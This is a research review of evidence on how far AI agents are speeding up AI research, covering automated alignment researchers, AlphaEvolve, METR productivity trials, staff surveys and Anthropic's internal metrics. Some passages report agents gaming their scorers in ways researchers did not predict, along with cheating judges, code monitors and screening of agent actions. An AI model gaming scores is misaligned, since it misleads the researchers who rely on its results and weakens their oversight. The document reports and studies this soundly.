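Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Each agent had its own workspace, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit. The project cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

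The comparison favours the agents because the two researchers tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also adjust their methods to the test data, because they could check their scores without limit. Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking maths answers and 47% on checking code, still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made results on code worse.

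Five days is not much less than seven, so the main gain was a better result with very little human time during the search. The search took many experiments, and each training run lasted up to two hours. The 800 hours were enough for several hundred runs, which was practical only because the models were small.

People influenced the choice of ideas by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

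In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when given more detailed guidance, whether a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice. Agents without a workflow first tested an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment. This fits the evidence on research taste, where models did much better with fast feedback. The agents could find out within hours whether an idea worked, so they didn't have to predict it.

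The result did not transfer cleanly to a production model. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task, to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure. The score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method with one simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspect they adapted the method poorly. But they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. People had to inspect the agents' work too, because some agents gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

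### Automated post-training

Chen, Wen and Kirchner addressed some of these limits in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion at the expense of the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw its score on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again.

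Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so it is probably too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

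Thirty runs that began from a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. In April, though, human hints had helped a great deal. The change may be due to the newer model or to the literature survey that all the agents in the later project read first. The agents also stayed close to that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique, much as the solutions in TasteVal reused known components.

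Anthropic then repeated the exercise on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training (the training that shapes a model's behaviour). In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is stronger evidence than the April trial that agents can do useful work on a production model, and the agent could search for methods on the large model itself instead of carrying one over from a small model. But the benchmarks covered only some of the faults a company has to worry about, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

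PostTrainBench measures a broader kind of post-training, and its scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2 and a new system, also called TrainExplorer, had reached 39.0, compared with 51.1 for the developers' own versions of the models. Both agents have passed the score of about 30 that Rank and colleagues expected to be fairly easy to reach by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. The developers' versions took far more compute, which makes their score harder to match, but they also have to be good at everything, while an agent has the advantage of training for one benchmark at a time.

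Some of this progress came from better organisation rather than better reasoning. TrainExplorer runs on GLM-5.2, which scores only 31.7 in an ordinary coding agent. Ordinary agents tend to keep refining their first strategy, whereas TrainExplorer starts by listing possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. It then changes one component per experiment, so that any difference can be traced to that component. The kind of structure seems to matter, because the April project found that a fixed workflow hurt. That workflow rushed agents into full experiments before they had tested their assumptions.

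### Automated search over programs

An earlier, simpler system, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), searches over computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic scorer. Language models propose changes, the scorer runs and ranks the new versions, and the best become starting points for further changes.

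AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken only about 5% of training time. A 1% cut saves a lot of money on a large run but little time. Staff time fell by more, because optimising this kind of code took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

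Google now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, where earlier efforts had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and a general release followed in July 2026. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists similar open-source systems built by other developers, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

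Scores during an automated search can also overstate how much the designs have improved. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between the starting design's error rate and the best possible one, but the designs improved less on the final test measures than the scores during the search suggested.

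The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed in March 2026 that a single coding agent can run a similar loop. His "autoresearch" agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's error falls. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made a larger but still small model train 11% faster. This speedup is more convincing than the count of 20, since some of those improvements may have been due to chance.

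Fewer than 3% of the experiments led to an improvement. That rate is good enough when an experiment takes about four minutes, but if each one took 23 hours, like the longest of Xin's weight decay runs, 700 of them would occupy a chip for nearly two years.

### Who did what

| Project | Question | Ideas | Code | Compute | Judgment of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Researchers | Agents, from vague hints by researchers | Agents, with researchers' baselines and tools | Anthropic | Scorer that researchers built; researchers also checked for gaming |
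| Fixing ten model faults | Researchers | Agents, mostly refining published methods | Agents | Researchers, with a fixed limit per method | Benchmarks that researchers chose; an AI monitor checked the code |
| PostTrainBench | Benchmark's designers | Agents | Agents, with no starting code | Designers, ten hours on one GPU | Existing benchmarks; an AI judge looked for cheating |
| AlphaEvolve | Engineers | Language models | Language models, from an engineer's starting program | Google | Scorer that engineers wrote |
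| Autoresearch | Karpathy | Agent | Agent, from an existing training script | Karpathy | Model's error after a short run; then a trial on a larger model |

In every case, people chose the question and the criteria for success, and AI did most of the remaining work. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good measures of success.

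That work can be expensive. The $18,000 for the April project excludes the time researchers spent building the tests, making them hard to game and repairing them when agents gamed them. In the August project, model use cost about $4 an hour per agent and researchers were paid $150 an hour, so a few days of human preparation can easily cost more than the agent's reasoning. A lab saves the most when it can reuse a scorer for many projects. For a question it will ask only once, building a reliable scorer may take longer than doing the research by hand.

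### Failures that go unreported

A successful project shows that agents can do the work under that project's conditions, but not how often they succeed. If a lab publishes three successes, readers can't tell whether it started three projects or thirty. The result also depends on the choice of problem, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked one that was unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

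Benchmarks made up of complete projects avoid part of this problem because every run counts. PostTrainBench averages 28 combinations of model and task, and a run in which the judge detects cheating gets the untrained model's score. Counting every run also reveals failures that a showcase could omit. Many agents stopped hours before their time was up, and when Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten. Epoch AI has also begun testing agents with the InnovationEval benchmark. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

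No figure is available for how many projects company staff gave to agents and later abandoned or redid. Agents could make this figure easier to collect. Wen and colleagues point out that agents' logs record every failed attempt by default, while researchers usually publish only what worked. A company could set its criteria for success in advance and then report the outcome of every project, including the hours people spent preparing and rescuing it. It would need the same count for projects that its researchers ran themselves, because many of those fail too.

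## Surveys of lab staff and timed productivity trials

Companies rarely publish how many projects their agents finish or abandon, but some ask their staff how much AI helps. To answer, staff have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and a timed trial suggests that people do this badly.

### Anthropic's staff polls

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

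Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question covered, and METR had already shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Earlier polls were much smaller. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, 16 employees estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from the same month and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence. METR criticized the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and said people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The later poll of 130 people addresses the sample size but not the other problems.

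By autumn, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. This is close to the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra infers from Anthropic's recent pace of progress. But the reports didn't come from a poll with a fixed question, so the rise from 4 to 12 may partly reflect different people answering a different question.

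METR has seen more of Anthropic's own evidence than other outsiders have. Between August and October 2026, it spent 11 weeks studying the company, reading employee surveys and interviewing roughly 15 staff (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

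### Speed, volume, value and pace

A survey respondent who answers "4 times" could mean the speedup on one task, the increase in output, the increase in the value of that output, or the speedup of the lab's research as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher writes a plotting script in one hour instead of ten and produces three times as much code over the whole week. Much of the extra code goes into dashboards the project didn't need, so the week's work is worth only 1.5 times as much to the team. Because the lab has no more chips than before, its research as a whole advances perhaps a quarter faster.

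Speed can rise a lot while value hardly changes. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the other 90%, repeating the week without AI would take

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks.

The academic could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9, although all that AI added was a small website.

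The answer also depends on which list of tasks the respondent has in mind. If a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes coding 4 times as fast, the same tasks now take five hours, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast. But most people would still work a full day. If the researcher still codes for four hours, that day's work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings without AI, which makes the researcher 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are correct, but the higher one counts tasks that the researcher might never have chosen to do without AI.

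METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys give the higher figure because they count the tasks they do now that they have AI. The March question asked about projects that staff would have worked on without AI, which should reduce this problem, but someone can stay on the same project and still add extra tools and checks.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter reading of a fourfold gain, under which Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools but each did four hours' work in every hour, without burning out. Cotra describes a tenfold gain in a similar way, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Such a gain is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

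Even a fourfold gain in this strict sense would not make a company's research 4 times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

gain in pace = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

With the same chips, a labour gain of 4 raises the pace by a factor of about 2.1. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, which under this formula means the labour gain was well below 3.5. The poll's median may have been too high, as Anthropic suspects, or respondents may have been thinking of speed or volume instead of value. The formula could also be wrong, since nobody has measured its exponents precisely.

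Volume is the easiest of the four quantities for a company to count, and Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day by mid-2026 as in 2024. But people write some code only because it has become easy to write. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check.

### METR's survey of technical workers

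METR tried to separate speed from value by asking about both. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. One question asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others asked about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

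- how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI

The median speedup was 3 times, and the median gains in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered its poll, and the same ratio held, a median of 4 times would correspond to a gain in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. That conversion is only a guess, because Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model and doing different work.

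The answers also show how hard the questions are. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to deliver last month's value should also say that they would have delivered about half of it in one month without AI, but there was a clear gap between the answers to the two questions. METR checked the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

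METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings that people overestimate these gains, and corrected for it. If so, their answers may be closer to the truth, or they may have corrected too much. AI may also help less with their work.

The sample has problems too. METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues, since they may give more grounded answers than people do about themselves.

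Respondents thought that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR was timing a different group of programmers in March 2025, and they worked more slowly with AI than without it.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR's trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on large projects they knew well. Each developer described a task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Developers recorded how long each task took and earned $150 an hour. When allowed to use AI, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with models such as Claude 3.5, according to Platformer.

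Forecasts had put the gain from AI at 24% to 40%, as Joel Becker, one of the researchers, discusses in Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, even though they had recently done the work themselves.

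Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks the main cause of the slowdown was that participants already knew their projects deeply. They had probably already dealt with the easy problems, and they reported that the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the code. Kwa adds that some of the error in their impressions came from inexperience with AI. Neither condition holds for much of the coding in today's AI labs, where researchers often write new code and use agents every day. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about labs in 2026, but the trial is still a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed when they haven't been checked against measurements.

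Developers also seem to have written more code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Kwa estimates that the ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had it. Counting lines would therefore have suggested that AI made developers more productive, even though the work took longer with it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

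| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by more than the trial measured. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The trial was therefore missing some of the tasks on which AI saved the most time.

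Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. People using agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers could apparently predict roughly where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks would have raised the average. But 12% is still far below the gains that people report in surveys.

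METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. METR is considering short, intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It could also assign each participant to use AI on all tasks or none. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants for an equally precise result.

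### Estimating time saved from agents' logs

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, so researchers can estimate the time saved without asking anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng tried this for METR (2026) with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

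Deng calculated the denominator by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. For the numerator, one language model summarised each transcript and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

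The seven people had factors ranging from about 1.5 to 13. Deng considers these a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff really were. They rarely used Claude Code where they expected it to fail, and they specialise in their own work, so they would have done it faster than a typical engineer. Time spent reading an agent's work without typing may also go uncounted, which would raise the factor.

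GPT-5's estimates were also rough. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates and found them usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. When several staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. People's impressions were too optimistic in the 2025 trial, but METR's staff had good reason to be cautious.

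Some of the saved time went to work of little value. Deng examined eight code changes by one employee and found that about 47% of the estimated time was for work the person wouldn't have done without AI. In an Anthropic staff survey that Deng cites, 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. Such work can still be useful, but it is probably much less valuable than its hours suggest.

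The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. In METR's trials, developers worked on tasks one at a time, so the trials may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But with only seven people, it isn't clear that running more agents caused the higher factor. The tasks people add to keep extra agents busy may also be less important.

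### Stages without a timed trial

METR's trials timed programmers working on existing software, so they measure little besides coding. The transcripts cover slightly more, because staff also asked agents for plans and explanations, but Deng's method gives a single figure for all tasks combined. No timed trial seems to have measured how much faster people choose experiments, manage training runs or interpret results when they have AI. TasteVal doesn't measure this either, because its human experts chose their experiments without AI help.

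For those stages, the evidence on how much time staff save is self-reported, and most of it doesn't separate the stages. The figure of 4 times in Anthropic's poll covers a researcher's whole output. METR asked survey respondents how they divided their time among activities and how much they used AI in each, but has published gains only for their work as a whole.

Two sources do distinguish between stages. Owen's 2024 interviews suggest that researchers could save the most time on coding and debugging. In April 2026, Anthropic said its own speedup was mainly in engineering, not in research judgment. This account agrees with the benchmarks, but it is the company's overall impression and predates the models that staff were using in the autumn.

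Chan and colleagues propose that companies survey staff regularly about each category of research task, which would show whether gains are spreading from coding to other stages. They also propose trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Surveys could also ask researchers how much value they would deliver with the same AI tools but half the experiment compute. If most said they would deliver nearly as much, chips would be a weaker limit than the arithmetic of training runs suggests. Timed trials would need to record machine time as well as staff time, or they would miss any gain from needing fewer runs.

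## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies record who wrote each change to the code, how each agent's session ended and how each new model scored. These records don't depend on anyone's impressions. Most of the published figures come from one lab, Anthropic, which chose what to release.

### How much of the code Claude writes

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These newer figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November ahead of the company's stock market listing, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*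 (2026).

In the second quarter, that multiple had been 8. A more than fivefold rise in three months is hard to read as a gain in productivity, since nobody suggests that Anthropic's research became five times as fast over the summer. Some of the rise may come from a change in counting. The earlier figure is for a typical engineer, while the later one seems to be an average, which a few people running many agents could pull up.

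Claude's share of the code is even less informative than the volume. Suppose engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest. Claude's share would be 1 − 1/8, or about 88%, at 8 times the 2024 volume, and 1 − 1/45, or about 98%, at 45 times. When the share is already this high, the volume can grow more than fivefold while the share rises by only about 10 percentage points.

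Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and Amdahl's law suggests why. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half their time coding, and every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the output of both research and code, as a reader of Kwa's note on Anthropic's figures pointed out. On the same assumptions, a 45-fold increase would require coding to have filled 98% of the engineer's time originally. Engineers must therefore be producing a lot of code that their old projects didn't need.

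In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface that customers' programs use) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have given anyone that long to do it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate what the company gained.

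Estimates of the extra code's value differ. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because low-value code becomes so easy to produce. Kwa calculated from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, which makes Kwa's assumption about quality more plausible for recent code.

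Other companies have published less. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. OpenAI's figures, such as its agents' 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, measure whether agents finish the tasks staff give them, but not what share of the company's work those tasks make up.

### Sessions that need no correction

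Session success is a better measure than the amount of code produced. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of Claude Code sessions that failed or needed correction fell from 74% to 24% in the six months to May 2026. For a researcher who supervises several agents, that drop may matter more than how fast each agent writes code.

The trend depends on which tasks staff give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. The figures understate Claude's progress if staff give it harder problems as they come to trust it, and overstate its progress if staff learn which problems to keep for themselves.

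The Claude model that grades the sessions can also pass a session in which the user missed the agent's mistake. A company could estimate how often that happens by having experts recheck a random sample of the sessions that passed.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures to be published regularly. They cover how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

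For the first measure, Anthropic's own models rate how far Claude or a person is in charge of the work, using a scale from Epoch AI. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, dates the 1% to March, so the rise took five or six months. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

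The two categories must overlap, since 26% and 90% add up to more than 100%. If the 90% includes everything Claude led, people led roughly two-thirds of the work with Claude's help and did less than a tenth without AI. That suggests AI now takes part in most stages of research, but people still direct most of the work.

These ratings don't measure speed, because the same share of Claude-led projects could accompany very different changes in the pace of research. In a hypothetical example, a lab with 100 projects led by people adds 35 small ones led by Claude. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 go no faster. If Claude instead took over 26 of the original 100, and those 26 no longer needed any staff time, the staff could do the remaining work in 74% of the original time. Their overall speedup would be about 1.35 times, or more if Claude also helped with the other 74.

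The rating also requires judgement, because when a person sets the goal and an agent plans every step, either could be said to lead. Anthropic's models rated work done by Anthropic's models, so having outside researchers rate a sample would make the figure easier to trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that, if the trend continued, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast is based on a few months of data. Claude has presumably taken over the easiest work first, so moving from 26% to 50% may require a kind of judgement that the first 26% did not.

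### Human review as a bottleneck

According to KSL, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. People can't closely read everything that so many agents produce. Anthropic had warned that human review would hold up AI development if people couldn't keep pace with the code. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

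If an engineer spent a tenth of each week reviewing code in 2024 and careful review still takes the same time per line, eight times as much code would take 80% of the week to review, and 45 times as much would take four and a half weeks of review every week. Long before a 45-fold increase, reviewers have to skim, skip some changes or have an AI read the code.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company tested this automated review on its past code, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is an improvement.

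The test covered bugs that had caused incidents on a public website. The bugs that matter most for the speed of research are those in research code that distort a result without causing a crash, and nobody seems to have published a catch rate for them.

Anthropic also screens every action its agents try to take. In August, it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. This screening can stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still run a badly designed experiment.

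Better reasoning could ease the review bottleneck by reducing mistakes and making AI reviewers better at finding them. A lab would save time only if its staff then reviewed less, and they would need good evidence that this was safe.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, after the data review and roughly fifteen staff interviews described earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied records on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and AI use, along with scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal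 systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
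| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks that, with these models included, one can no longer argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the old pace, as one could from public models alone.

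The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also suggests that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary recent year look like an acceleration. Interpretation is also difficult because Anthropic's newest models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

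The arrival of reasoning models doesn't explain the ratio. Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress on its index to April 2024, and almost all of METR's baseline comes after that date, so the acceleration METR found is in addition to the earlier one. Later improvements in reasoning could still have contributed to it, both by raising the scores directly and by making Claude more useful to the people who build the next model.

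Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators found an acceleration because they expected one. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work, which was mostly data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

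METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and others dispute it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

According to METR, AI working entirely on its own cannot yet produce major advances in the parts of model training that matter most. Some of Anthropic's researchers told METR, however, that they see "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR's assessment fits Anthropic's own ratings, in which Claude leads a quarter of the work but does none of it alone. If METR and Anthropic are both right, the company's progress roughly doubled while people still made the most important decisions, and most of AI's effect so far has come through work that people direct.

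METR gives no separate figures for the stages of model development, and its main estimate covers well-specified tasks. The AECI trend would look the same whether a doubled rate came from faster coding, better choices of experiments, or both.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the main subjects of the evidence that METR saw but couldn't describe:

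- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks
- details of forecasts

The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they measure how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same capability, which is closer to the output of research than lines of code or hours saved. If algorithmic efficiency rose fast while experiment compute grew little, that would suggest that better thinking was making up for scarce chips.

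Comparing the stages of research requires details about their bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But outsiders can't see how close Anthropic came to running short of chips, reviewers or good ideas, or whether it relieved one shortage by spending more. A lab that doubles its experiment compute every few months may have no visible shortage of chips, even though its research would slow down if it stopped buying more.

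Even the full evidence might not be conclusive. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities research, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. According to Anthropic's own published figures, which remain unverified, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. The company calls these figures conservative because when work served both purposes equally, it counted that work as capabilities work.

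### The August Risk Report

In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which summarises the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

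The private version, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central private estimate of the acceleration factor was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

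The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measures. METR's interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether Anthropic was slightly above or below 2. But a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that Anthropic was well short of a doubling, when its own best estimate was almost 2.

Anthropic's factor and METR's ratio also have different baselines. Anthropic compares its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compares recent progress with earlier progress, when Claude was already helping. If, to use invented numbers, AI made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period and 2 times as fast now, AI alone would have accelerated progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1.9 therefore doesn't directly confirm or refute an estimate just below 2.

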